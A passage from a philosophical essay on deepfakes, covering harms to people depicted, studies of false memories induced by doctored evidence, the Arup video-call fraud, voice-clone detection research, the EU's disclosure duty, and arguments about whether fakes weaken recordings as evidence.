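An imposter text message can do something similar. In Kristen Roupenian's short story "Cat Person", a student called Margot has been ignoring messages from a man she wants to get rid of. Her friend grabs her phone and texts him bluntly that Margot isn't interested. Margot is horrified, but the message is accurate and she can't bring herself to correct it. Rini and Cohen use the story to show that low-tech fakes can put people in this position. It doesn't quite fit their definition, because nobody makes Margot say anything. She loses the chance to say it in her own way, which is a complaint about imposter speech.

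The definition also depends heavily on the word "illegitimately". Reporters press politicians to talk about their genuine affairs too, and few people would say that this always wrongs them. The pressure in the pig case seems illegitimate because somebody manufactured the reason for it. But the politician weighs his options and decides that a denial is the least bad one, whereas an exhausted suspect may hardly be deciding at all. It is more accurate to say that the faker left the politician with worse choices than that the faker overrode his agency. He still has a complaint, but a weaker one than the suspect's.

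Private people may be pressured to withdraw from their studies and social activities. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), an interview study, begins with a 23-year-old university student it calls Riya. Other students circulated sexually explicit images with her manipulated face, and the images soon reached her friends and relatives. People pressured her to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. Riya wanted to go to the police, but she decided they would not be able to identify the culprits, and she feared that a complaint would attract journalists, make the harm worse and provoke retaliation.

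Riya had been an outspoken student, and the fake made it dangerous for her to speak. Rini and Cohen define illocutionary harm as being made to talk, so her silence strictly falls outside it. It would be easy to widen the definition to include it, since Riya and the politician both lost control over whether to speak about something. *My body is not your Porn* describes a teacher who had even more to answer, because a student opened a social media account in her name and posted invented messages alongside sexual deepfakes made from her family's wedding photographs.

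### Panoptic gaslighting

The target of a deepfake can also be its audience. Rini and Cohen imagine that you are one of three friends who compete for each other's attention. One friend claims to have heard you say terrible things about the other, but you do not remember doing so. She then finds a video on her phone, apparently a year old, that shows you slightly drunk in your usual pub, saying those things. You might suspect a trick, but you might also conclude that you had said them and forgotten.

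Faked recordings can be used for gaslighting, which means manipulating people into thinking that their memories and perceptions have no basis. In panoptic gaslighting, somebody posts a stream of slightly altered videos of events the target attended, such as last night's party or last week's dinner. Each video differs from what the target remembers by a detail too small to argue about, and eventually the target stops trusting their memory in general.

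Rini and Cohen regard the harm to a person's memory as the most speculative of their three harms, and also the most likely to be new rather than an easier way of doing old harms. On some theories of personal identity, memories of earlier experiences make someone the same person over time, so a person who accepts false memories or doubts all their memories loses part of that connection. They also quote the philosopher Trudy Govier, who argues that people need to trust their own memory and judgment to withstand attacks from others and keep their self-respect. More mundanely, a fake video of someone making a bet or a promise could cost them money, and scrupulous people would be the most likely to pay.

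A faked recording might change what its target believes about their own past. The evidence cited here comes from experiments in which psychologists did this with doctored pictures, rather than from a real case.

### The doctored-evidence experiments

*Innocent But Proven Guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2008) reports an experiment on whether faked video can lead people to confess to something they didn't do. The researchers filmed students at the University of Warwick playing a quiz game in which they took fake money from a "bank" after a right answer and returned money after a wrong one. When the students came back a few hours later, an experimenter falsely accused them of taking money after a wrong answer. Half of them saw a video that appeared to show this, in which the researchers had replaced the green tick on the computer screen with a red cross. The others were only told that such a video existed.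 The experimenter then asked them to sign a confession, which would cost them their £6 payment.

Afterwards, an actor posing as another participant asked the students in the waiting room what had happened. Independent observers used these conversations to judge whether the students believed they had done what they were accused of. A second experiment repeated the procedure with a less plausible accusation, that the student had wrongly taken money three times. Each experiment had 30 students.

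| Accusation | Group | Signed | Fully believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Saw the fake video | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Once | Only told of a video | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Three times | Saw the fake video | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Three times | Only told of a video | 14 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Seeing the video had little effect on whether people signed a confession, but a large effect on whether they believed a less plausible accusation. The experiments had no group accused without mention of a video, so Nash and Wade acknowledge that they cannot say how many people would have confessed anyway. The offence was also one that a student could commit by mistake, which is easier to accept than having insulted a friend.

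The 30 students who saw a fake video mostly came to believe that they had taken the money without remembering it. When the actor asked one of them if they remembered doing it, the student said, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear". Three of the 30 described how it had happened and another four speculated about it, which is fewer than Rini and Cohen suggest when they write that many participants made up plausible stories to explain why they might have cheated.

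In *It Must Be My Favourite Brand* (Hellenthal, Howe and Knott, 2016), participants reported remembering choices they had not made. Fifty people each chose twelve branded products for a basket, and the researchers photographed them with it. A week later they saw the photograph again, with four of the products replaced by rival brands they liked less. The next day they took a surprise test on what they had originally chosen. They accepted 69% of the substituted brands as their own choices and recognised only 30% of the brands that had been replaced. They were right 95% of the time about products left unchanged in the photograph.

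These errors were less firm than the first figure suggests. When participants could say where they had seen each brand, they attributed only 32% of the substituted brands to their original basket and recognised many of the others from the photograph. Their liking for the falsely remembered brands rose by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. Five of the six participants who suspected that something was wrong with the picture accepted none of the substitutes.

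The psychologist Linda Henkel induced memory errors with photographs that were not faked. In *Photograph‐induced memory errors* (2011), participants performed simple actions, such as breaking a pencil, and imagined performing others. People who later saw a photograph of the finished action were more likely to claim falsely that they had performed it. For actions they had not even imagined, these errors increased the more often they saw the photographs. Rini and Cohen describe the pictures as faked photographs of the participants, but Henkel's abstract mentions only pictures of the completed actions.

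Unlike these studies, *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning. The researchers showed 200 Americans 24 pictures, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. Some people saw the same pictures again, while others saw versions edited with AI, turned into short AI videos, or both. The edits altered twelve of the pictures, for example by adding soldiers or changing a bride's expression. On the questions about these pictures, people who had seen the originals twice gave an average of 2.3 false answers, compared with 3.8 for those who saw edited pictures and 4.6 for those who saw videos made from edited pictures.

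Each group saw a label describing the second set as enhanced, so a vague label like this does not prevent the effect. But the pictures showed strangers and public scenes, and misremembering whether a bride in a photograph smiled is very different from misremembering your own conduct.

People have started running a version of the missing experiment on themselves. OpenAI's Sora app, which has since closed, let users put a replica of themselves into any scene they described. Andrew Deutsch, who has worked in animation for 20 years, told Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist and journalist, that a few weeks after making a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore, he was getting his dog ready for a walk when he felt something like a faint memory of the climb. Another user, Elena Piech, was most unsettled by videos set in her own flat, which the app got about 65% right.

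These are two anecdotes, and both people knew they had made the videos. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who studies false memories and one of Pataranutaporn's co-authors, told Requarth that plausibility matters, because someone who sees a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison will know they were never there. *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent study that fits this. Highly plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only if the researchers suggested that the event had happened just once. A gaslighter would therefore do better to fake a different small incident each time than to try, as Rini and Cohen imagine, to persuade someone that they always behave badly.

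Their friend in the pub was easy to fool partly because they supposed she had never heard of deepfakes. Few people in 2026 are so unaware, and the results from Hellenthal's suspicious participants suggest that suspicion helps. But a person who knows the video may be fake still does not know whether it is, and has less evidence to check a memory against. Requarth and his wife disagree about whether they once took a yoga class together, and he searched years of his phone's location data to settle it. Someone who suspects another person has tampered with their records cannot settle such arguments that way.

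Abusive partners sometimes also gaslight their victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people use sexual deepfakes in intimate partner abuse, but this is not evidence that abusers fake recordings of everyday events. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* raises the possibility that survivors' memories of real abuse could become distorted when offenders use their likeness to make new material, but it presents this as a risk, not a finding.

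### Which harms need a convincing recording?

The table compares the three harms with what somebody could do using older methods.

| Harm | Rumour | Imposter text message | Clipped video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual domination | No | No | Barely, since the editor can only rearrange what the target did |
| Illocutionary harm | Yes, if enough people hear it | Yes, if the target has to disown it | Yes |
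| Panoptic gaslighting | Yes, if people the target trusts keep repeating it | Yes, if it turns up among the target's own sent messages | Yes |

Illocutionary harm depends on people's attention or belief, and a recording is only one way to get either. The pig video works because it is funny and widely seen, so a crude one would work too. The imagined de Rossi video has to be convincing, but a forged letter to a newspaper might have forced her to respond in the same way. Rini and Cohen accept that, strictly speaking, people could inflict both this harm and virtual domination without deepfakes. Their argument is that deepfakes have made it much easier.

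Gaslighting requires evidence that the target finds credible, but the evidence doesn't have to be a recording. Nash and Wade describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to avoid pressing a certain computer key, and the computer crashed anyway. When the task was fast and a false witness claimed to have seen them press the key, everyone confessed, and 65% told another person that they had done it. Nash and Wade also cite a 2005 study in which written descriptions of a false event created more false beliefs than doctored photographs did.

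Seeing a fake video seems to persuade people more than hearing about one when they have a fresh memory that contradicts it. In Nash and Wade's second experiment, the students had played the game only hours earlier, and few of those who only heard about the video came to believe the accusation. *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* (Wade, Green and Nash, 2010) reports a similar result when people were asked to testify against somebody else. Those who saw a fake video were three times as likely to sign a statement as those who only heard about one. This matters for gaslighting, because a target whose friends also believe the video has nobody to confirm what really happened.

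But Nash and Wade made the Warwick video with ordinary editing software rather than deepfake tools. They changed one symbol on a screen, and everything else in the footage was genuine, including the student. Deepfakes differ from clipped videos mainly in that they can show a person doing anything. That ability may be of little use to a gaslighter, whose fakes have to stay close to what the target actually did.

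## Who is wronged when a deepfake deceives its audience?

A gaslighter who fakes videos of his victim deceives the person he depicts. In most frauds and political hoaxes, the person depicted is not the person deceived. The makers of the Zelenskyy video imitated him to mislead many other people, who had a complaint of their own and would have had it even if he had not minded.

### Three ways to deceive a clerk

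Suppose an accounts clerk sends a large sum to a fraudster because she thinks her company's finance director wants it paid. A colleague could have told her, falsely, that the director had approved the payment. Somebody could have sent her a fake recording of a meeting in which the director approved it. Or the fraudster could have phoned her using a clone of the director's voice and told her to pay. The company loses the same amount in each case, but the deceiver interferes with the clerk's judgement in different ways.

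When a colleague lies to someone, he asks her to take his word. She believes him because he presents the statement as true and she thinks he would know. If it turns out to be false, she can demand an explanation from him, since he vouched for it.

A recording can serve as evidence without anyone vouching for it, as Moran observed of photographs. The clerk draws her own conclusion from it, as a detective does from a footprint. Her reasoning may be good, but somebody has tampered with the evidence. It is also less clear whom she can hold responsible. The person who forwarded the recording may have believed it too, and its maker never told her anything. The maker is still to blame for her mistake, but she cannot accuse him of breaking his word.

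By cloning the director's voice, the caller exploits the employee's habit, learned over years, of recognising the director and doing what he asks. The caller has earned none of that trust, and she would hang up if he used his own voice. While the deception lasts, she holds the wrong man responsible, because she believes the director gave the order and will have to answer for it. The director also has a complaint, because she may hesitate the next time he rings with an urgent request.

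These methods are often used together. The caller, for example, also lies when he gives the director's name. None of them needs machine learning. Forged minutes of a meeting are planted evidence too, and Arnaud du Tilh for three years exploited the trust that people in Artigat had in Martin Guerre by impersonating him.

### Distorting the facts

*Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (Flattery and Miller, 2024) uses an account of dishonesty that covers all three cases. On this account, a person acts dishonestly if she intentionally distorts the facts as she sees them, in a context she understands to be factual. "Intentionally" here means only "not by accident". Because the account refers to the facts as she sees them, someone who sincerely reported five thousand years ago that the Earth was flat was mistaken but not dishonest. A context is factual if the facts matter in it and she thinks many people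 will expect her to represent them. A superhero film is not such a context, so its makers are not dishonest when they show people flying.

People can be dishonest without speaking. Flattery and Miller give the examples of a salesman who paints over the rust on a car's roof and a policeman who plants drugs on somebody during a raid. People can also be dishonest without lying. They can mislead, by saying something true in the hope that the listener will infer something false, or bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, by saying whatever suits their purpose without caring whether it is true.

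Flattery and Miller then work through an invented case. Amy and Bob agree to appear in a pornographic film. Chuck replaces Amy's face and voice with those of Dana, a public figure who has nothing to do with pornography. He posts the result on a forum, partly hoping that some people will think it is genuine. Ed finds it there and links to it on a popular social media site.

Besides falsely showing Dana having sex with Bob, the clip gives her Amy's body and makes it look as if she was filmed, knew it and agreed to it. Bob did have sex on film, but not with Dana, so Chuck misrepresents him too. If Chuck leaves the production company's name in the credits, he also makes it look as if the company filmed Dana.

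Chuck probably never thought about most of this, so he may not have distorted these facts intentionally. On a strict reading, he is dishonest only about those he had in mind. Flattery and Miller prefer a looser reading, on which he is also responsible for any falsehood that follows from what he intended, if a moment's thought would have revealed it and would not have stopped him. They compare him to a man who sets out to make an acquaintance look foolish without considering that this will embarrass the acquaintance. The looser reading seems fairer to Dana, because it may matter a good deal to her whether people think somebody filmed her secretly or she chose to make pornography, even if Chuck never considered the difference.

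If Ed knew the clip was fake and wanted others to think it was real, spreading it resembles lying. If he knew it was fake but only wanted people to enjoy it, spreading it resembles bullshitting. If he thought it was genuine, he was not dishonest, though he may have wronged Dana in another way by spreading it.

Flattery and Miller lean towards saying that Chuck would not have been dishonest if he had made the clip only for himself, because he would not have distorted anything to anyone. Posting it on a forum where everybody expects deepfakes might not be dishonest either, unless he hoped it would spread to people who did not expect them. If Dana has a complaint in these cases, it must be one of those described earlier, about the use of her face.

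This account describes what the deceiver does and leaves open how badly he wrongs each person. Viewers who believe Chuck's clip have been fooled, but few would say they are its main victims. In the clerk's case, the person deceived fares worse, since she may lose her job while the director loses little. The account also gives no reason to treat deepfakes as a new kind of dishonesty. Someone who forges a diary misrepresents what its supposed author wrote, when she wrote it and what she thought. A faked clip usually contains more falsehoods than a forged diary because it shows more, including a body, a place and other people.

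### Why well-meant deepfakes can be dishonest

Flattery and Miller argue that a good cause does not make a deepfake honest. To push world leaders to act on AIDS, the French charity Solidarité Sida released a deepfake of Donald Trump dismissing concerns about the disease. The malaria campaign that had David Beckham appear to speak nine languages told the truth about malaria, but Beckham spoke only English for it, and the charity knew that. Flattery and Miller call the Beckham campaign partly dishonest. They reach a similar verdict on the synthetic Salvador Dalí, the recording of Kennedy's undelivered speech, and even a phone app that puts users' faces on professional dancers. Someone who posts such a clip for fun makes it look as if they can dance.

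They hold that there is a moral reason against dishonesty, but that a good enough purpose can outweigh it, as when families lied to the Gestapo about the Jews they were hiding. They doubt that the charities needed to be dishonest, because Beckham could have spoken English with subtitles or learned a few sentences.

Some of these verdicts are too harsh by the account's own standard. Flattery and Miller excuse a video that put Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence's body, because the mismatch is so obvious that nobody would expect it to represent the facts. A visitor who meets a talking Dalí, decades after the painter's death, is hardly more likely to be misled. The same goes for Beckham's borrowed voices. The account fits the Kennedy recording better, since a listener could easily mistake it for a speech he gave.

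### The Arup fraud and a forged payment letter

In January 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup received messages and an email, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, proposing a confidential transaction. According to China Daily (2024), he had doubts but joined a video conference, where his suspicions faded after he saw someone who looked like the chief financial officer, along with several colleagues. *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024) reported that everyone else on the call was fake and that the fraudsters had used video and audio of the real people found on YouTube. Within a week he made 15 transfers, worth about US$25.6 million in total. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, according to Fortune (2024).

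The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, explains that the fraudsters had prepared the video conference in advance, so they never interacted with the employee during it. To the employee, it must still have felt like a live meeting. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* adds that the fake officer spent most of the call giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry. The fraudsters sent the rest of their orders by instant message. In May 2024, someone used the same trick on another company, playing altered footage in a call of nearly half an hour and asking for almost HK$4 million.

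If the fraudsters had instead tricked the employee with a letter bearing the officer's forged signature, they would still have wronged at least the officer, by giving orders in his name, and the employee, by getting him to do something he would never have agreed to. Arup would have lost the same money. The email that opened the real fraud was in effect such a letter, and it made the employee suspicious. The video added apparent evidence that the officer was behind the request. It also showed the employee colleagues who seemed to find the request normal, which no letter can do.

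A fraudster who can converse with his victim can also answer the question that would have exposed a forged letter, notice that she is wavering, and press her to act before she consults anybody. The Hong Kong police advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head, and to test them through conversation. A recording fails both tests, but a live impostor who has done his research may pass the second, as du Tilh did.

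Talking to the victim live in a cloned voice may make the wrong somewhat worse, because the impostor hears each of her doubts and chooses to overcome it, whereas the forger of a letter deceives her once and from a distance. But swindlers have always talked victims out of their doubts, and cloning only lets them do it without being skilled mimics.

### How well people recognise a cloned voice

Listeners are easy to fool, at least when they do not know the speaker well. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) reports an experiment in which people heard pairs of clips and judged whether both had the same speaker. The table gives the share of pairs they attributed to one speaker.

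| Pair of clips | Median listener | Middle half of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% | 85.7% to 100% |
| A real clip and an AI clone of that person | 83.3% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Clips of two people with similar voices | 11.1% | 0% to 22.2% |

The last row shows that people were not answering "same" every time. The clones were still imperfect, as only 26.6% of listeners accepted the clone on every trial, compared with 58.6% who accepted every genuine pair.

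Comparing two clips is different from recognising a friend on the telephone. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) tested listeners on voices they did not know, and notes that people remember the voices of partners and friends much more firmly. A clone that fools strangers may therefore fail with a husband, though an employee who has met the chief financial officer twice is probably closer to a stranger. People can also be fooled by a clone of a voice they know. Cavedon-Taylor notes that in the 2019 fraud on a British energy firm, the employee who sent the money was acquainted with the chief executive whose voice he thought he heard.

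Victims often blame themselves afterwards, and their employers may blame them too. The evidence suggests that failing to recognise a fake voice is not a good reason to blame them. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated speech but did not make them better at telling it from real speech. It is fairer to ask whether the employee had a way to check the order and whether the company had told her to use it.

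### What the losses show

The latest official American figures suggest that most impostors still don't use deepfakes. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, Americans and others lost $3.05 billion in 2025 to "business email compromise", the modern version of the forged payment letter. In one case, an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase when they received an email, apparently from the title company, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account.

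For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion lost to online crime. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Business email fraud involving AI came to a little over $30 million, about 1% of all business email fraud losses, and calls that used a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress came to just over $5 million.

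These figures are rough. The FBI thinks the AI total may be too low, and victims who never realise that a voice was synthetic cannot report that it was. But the total also includes fake social media profiles and identity documents, which may not be deepfakes of anyone. Even if the true losses from cloned voices were ten times the reported figure, losses from forged emails would still be far larger.

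Financial loss is also a poor measure of the wrong. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes fraudsters who impersonate senior American officials in messages to the officials' relatives and friends. The FBI has also warned that people posing as its staff, some using AI-generated videos, cheat people who have already been defrauded. Besides losing money, these victims learn that a message from a relative or an offer of help may be a fraud.

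### Voters

According to Cavedon-Taylor, Diakopoulos and Johnson claim that an election deepfake wrongs voters as well as the candidate. Suppose a faked clip shows a candidate shouting racial slurs, and a voter who believes it switches to the other side. She is entitled to decide for herself whom to support, and her decision depends partly on what she believes the candidates have done. The faker deliberately gives her a false belief about this to steer her towards the result he wants. He therefore violates her autonomy, meaning her authority to run her own life by her own judgement.

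The claim explains why voters have a complaint even if the better candidate wins. It also applies to a politician who lies about an opponent's record and to whoever forged the Zinoviev letter, so it does not single out deepfakes. It is also unclear what the claim implies about voters who see through a fake. Trying to manipulate them is disrespectful, but they have still made up their own minds.

A fake may also influence voters who do not believe it, as in Cavedon-Taylor's example, which is much like Rini and Cohen's pig video. The faker has not deceived these voters, so if they are wronged, it must be because the fake bypasses their judgement. Cartoons and crude photomontages bypass judgement too, and few people think their makers violate anyone's autonomy.

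### The catch-22

Cavedon-Taylor doubts that deepfakes have done elections much harm so far. Ron DeSantis's campaign for the 2024 Republican nomination used deepfake stills of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government doctor whom many Republicans disliked, but about half a year later DeSantis dropped out and endorsed Trump. A review of similar attempts in ten other countries during 2023 also found little effect on the results. Sexual deepfakes, by contrast, began hurting women almost at once.

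He explains this by arguing that politics is already so full of spin, broken promises and lies that voters are skeptical of most of what they encounter, so a deepfake is hardly worth the trouble of making. He doesn't think poor quality is the reason, because cloned voices were already good enough for fraud in 2019.

This leads to the dilemma in his title. If countries leave their politics as it is, the lies and spin continue. If they make politicians more truthful, voters will probably become more trusting, and a deepfake they would now dismiss could decide an election. So deepfakes give people a reason not to make politics more honest, although democracy needs well-informed voters. He calls this view nihilistic, but claims only that it is possible and that the reason could be outweighed.

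One objection is that honest politicians would help by denouncing fakes of their opponents. Cavedon-Taylor replies that this would be admirable but is more than voters can reasonably expect of a rival during a campaign. A politician's own denial would not be enough either, since it would be sensible to investigate a plausible video of wrongdoing however honest the person in it seemed.

The argument is weakest where it moves from trust in politicians to trust in clips. Someone who learns that her doctor is reliable does not start to believe anonymous leaflets about medicine. Voters might become more credulous about political information in general, as he supposes, but they might instead learn which sources deserve their trust. The investigation he recommends would also be easier in a country with honest officials and a careful press. He offers no evidence for the causal claim beyond its plausibility,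 which he says is all his argument needs.

The lack of visible effects on elections also does not weaken the complaint about autonomy. A voter fooled by a deepfake is wronged even if too few voters are fooled to change the result. If Cavedon-Taylor is right that voters are protected mainly by their cynicism, that is little comfort, because their cynicism means they have given up on learning much from politicians.

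### Events that never happened

Some political fakes show nobody in particular. In May 2023 a picture of black smoke beside the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media. American share prices dipped briefly, and the local fire service had to announce that there had been no explosion. The picture used no one's face or voice, so neither de Ruiter's right to digital self-representation nor the idea of persona plagiarism applies. The people wronged were those who believed it, and perhaps those who sold shares because of it.

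Flattery and Miller's account applies to this case unchanged, since it does not refer to a target. It would also cover a faked video of ballot papers burning behind a polling station. Such a video could harm people it does not identify, for instance if viewers blame the election staff or a local minority. Those people could say that the maker had falsely accused them, even though he had not used their likeness.

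A fake of this kind is sometimes harder to rebut than a fake of a person. Tom Waits could at least deny that he was the singer, but when a video shows a fire in an unnamed street, there may be nobody in a position to deny it. Newspapers had the same difficulty with staged photographs and, long before that, with rumours of distant battles.

### The European duty to disclose

European law deals with the audience's complaint more directly than with the target's. Bukingolts cites Article 50 of the EU's AI Act as an example of governments' emphasis on openness about where content comes from. It requires people and organisations that use AI to make or alter a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The disclosure must be clear and made by the time someone first sees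 or hears the content. Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works may disclose in a way that does not spoil the work.

This duty addresses the wrong of deceiving people about where a recording came from, whether or not the target consented. A company that publishes an unlabelled synthetic video of its chief executive breaches the duty even if the executive approved every word, while a clearly labelled deepfake can comply even if its target never agreed to it. The duty also covers a faked explosion, because the Act's definition of a deepfake includes places and events.

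Flattery and Miller think a labelled deepfake is probably honest if its maker adds the label to prevent deception and believes it will work. A maker who adds one only to stay out of trouble, while hoping some viewers will miss it, may satisfy the law but is still dishonest by their standard.

They also point out how easily labels fail. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party published a deepfake of Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. At the end the fake Trump said that climate change was fake, "just like this video", but some viewers were fooled anyway. The European rule on timing would prohibit a disclosure that comes only at the end. It does not stop a stranger from cropping out a watermark and reposting the clip, and a maker who expects this cannot honestly rely on the watermark.

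Fraudsters will never label a call like the one to Arup's employee, since a label would make the fraud fail. To punish them, prosecutors have to rely on fraud law, which applies equally to a forged letter.

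## Do deepfakes threaten knowledge in a way that earlier fakes did not?

A Ukrainian who saw through the fake Zelenskyy video in March 2022 may still have hesitated to believe the president's next genuine address. Philosophers disagree about whether deepfakes make this kind of doubt worse than earlier fakes did. Regina Rini thinks deepfakes could make recordings a weaker kind of evidence, and Don Fallis thinks recordings will carry less information than before. Joshua Habgood-Coote and others reply that people have always depended on the honesty of whoever made a recording, and that deepfakes only make this more obvious.

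### Why photographs seemed special

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, uses two pictures of Queen Victoria's Pekingese, Looty, to explain a view that the philosopher Kendall Walton put forward in 1984. Friedrich Wilhelm Keyl painted the dog in 1861, and William Bambridge photographed her in 1865. According to Walton, someone who looks at the photograph literally sees Looty, across time, much as they might see a distant dog through a telescope. Someone who looks at the painting sees only Keyl's representation of her.

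The difference comes from how each picture was produced. Keyl painted what he believed was in front of him, so if he had wrongly thought that Looty had a white paw, he would have painted one. Bambridge could pose the dog and choose his moment, but his beliefs about her paws did not affect the photograph, which could show something he had not noticed.

Many philosophers find it odd to say that a photograph lets us see a dog that died in the nineteenth century. In 2004, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin offered a more modest account, which treats photographs as "spatially agnostic" sources of information, as Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) report in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*. Someone who meets a dog learns what it looks like and where it is, while a photograph shows what the dog looked like but not where it is now. On this account, photographs are good evidence because they carry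 a lot of reliable information about how things look, whether or not we see the things themselves through them.

Rini relies most on a third view, that of Dan Cavedon-Taylor, who holds that photographs give people perceptual knowledge, while handmade pictures give only testimonial knowledge, the kind people get by taking someone's word. Rini once saw a painting in Berlin of a Greek temple at Agrigento in Sicily, and it looked wrong to her because she had visited the temple. A photograph later showed that the painter, Leo von Klenze, had used an impossible viewing angle. She trusted the photograph over the painting without knowing anything about the photographer.

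### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini's argument starts from testimony. Most of what people know comes from others, and it's reasonable to believe others partly because anyone who keeps saying false things gets a reputation as a liar or a fool. Rini calls recordings an epistemic backstop because she thinks they support this arrangement in two ways.

One use of recordings is to correct false testimony after the event. Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. In 1974 he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Even his closest defenders turned against him, and he resigned within weeks.

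Recordings also deter people from giving false testimony in the first place, and Rini considers this role the more important one. In May 2017 Donald Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey, who said it was retaliation for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations. No tapes emerged, but many observers found Comey more credible because he must have known that a president might be recording him and so had good reason to tell the truth.

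Rini suspects that people give false testimony much less often than they did before recording was widespread, but she offers no measurements. She also limits the claim mainly to public events, since most people do not expect to be recorded at home.

Rini fears a series of "backstop crises." Suppose a recording emerges of a politician saying something disgraceful, and the politician insists that it is a deepfake. Experts argue on television about the politician's lip movements, and the public splits along party lines. Rini thinks the dispute does damage whoever is right, because everyone learns that people can reasonably challenge an apparently decisive recording. Something similar happened in Gabon in late 2018, when opponents of President Ali Bongo claimed that a video of him was machine-generated. The video was probably genuine, but the claim contributed to an attempted coup.

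After enough of these crises, Rini argues, recordings would become "no more authoritative than paintings". Viewers would be relying on the maker's word, so a recording could no longer settle a dispute between two people's accounts, and people would have less reason to fear that a recording would contradict them. Watching a recording would change in kind, from something like seeing an event to something like being told about it.

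The obvious objection is that anyone has been able to doctor photographs in Photoshop for decades, and testimony has not collapsed. Rini gives four reasons to expect worse from deepfakes:

1. Recordings resemble everyday experience more closely than stills do, so losing faith in them may be more disturbing.
2. A faker can respond quickly to a challenge. In 2016 Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, denied grabbing a reporter's arm, and the campaign pointed out that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. They were convincing partly because nobody could have faked them overnight.
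3. People can produce deepfakes in bulk and flood the public with conflicting videos, until it gives up on working out which to believe.
4. People can check a doubtful photograph against a video. In 2019 a still seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a rally, and a journalist looked for video of the event to find out whether the still was real.

The fourth reason is the most interesting because it explains why Photoshop did so little damage. Still photographs may already have become no more reliable than testimony, but video could make up for the loss. If video becomes equally unreliable, no better kind of recording can replace it. People would still have documents, physical traces and other witnesses, as they did before photography, but these take longer to collect, and few viewers can collect them themselves.

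### How much a video tells its viewers

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues instead that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information. As Atencia-Linares and Artiga set it out, a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more likely when it is true than when it is false. The bigger the ratio between the two probabilities, the more information the signal carries.

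Their example is the coral snake, whose bright stripes warn predators that it is venomous. Some harmless milk snakes have similar stripes. The more of these milk snakes there are, the less a predator can learn from the stripes, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

The same reasoning applies to videos. Suppose people make 10,000 allegations of some kind, such as that an official took a bribe, and one in ten is true. Genuine videos turn up for 500 of the 1,000 true allegations. The table shows how the value of a video as evidence depends on how many false allegations come with a convincing fake.

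| Share of false allegations with a fake video | Genuine videos | Fake videos | Ratio of the two probabilities | Chance that an allegation with a video is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 9 | 500 | 98% |
| 1% | 500 | 90 | 50 | 85% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 10 | 53% |
| 50% | 500 | 4,500 | 1 | 10% |

When fakes are rare, a video raises the probability of the allegation from 10% to about 98%. When somebody fakes a video for one false allegation in twenty, a video raises it only to about 53%, so viewers who believe the video are wrong nearly half the time. In the last row, a video is as likely to appear for a false allegation as for a true one, so the probability stays at 10%.

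By the same calculation, deepfakes mainly weaken videos as evidence for surprising claims, which are also the claims for which people most want a video. If nine allegations in ten were true to begin with, a video would still make an allegation about 99% likely, even with fakes for 5% of the false ones. The absence of a video is about as informative as before. It lowers the probability of the bribe from 10% to a little over 5%, whether fakes are rare or appear for 5% of the false allegations.

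A second video also helps less than it used to. In the 5% row, a second, independent video would raise the probability from 53% to about 92%. But if whoever faked the first video can fake another angle just as easily, the two are not independent, and the probability will rise less. This puts numbers on Rini's point about Lewandowski.

These numbers are invented, and a single rate of faking is a simplification, since fakers choose their subjects and rarely fake routine events such as council meetings. But the example shows how a change in degree could feel like a change in kind. Most people would simply believe a video at 98%, but at 53% they would want to know who made it. Fallis describes the evidence, while Rini describes a change in how people treat it, so both could be right.

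On Fallis's account, however, deepfakes differ from older fakes at most in degree. Retouched photographs and forged letters also reduced the information that genuine ones carried. Deepfakes have a greater effect of this kind only if they are more convincing.

### Can one deepfake spoil the rest?

Fallis considers how strong the evidence is. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, asks when a true belief based on a video counts as knowledge. On one theory, a very small number of deepfakes would be enough to stop such a belief from counting as knowledge.

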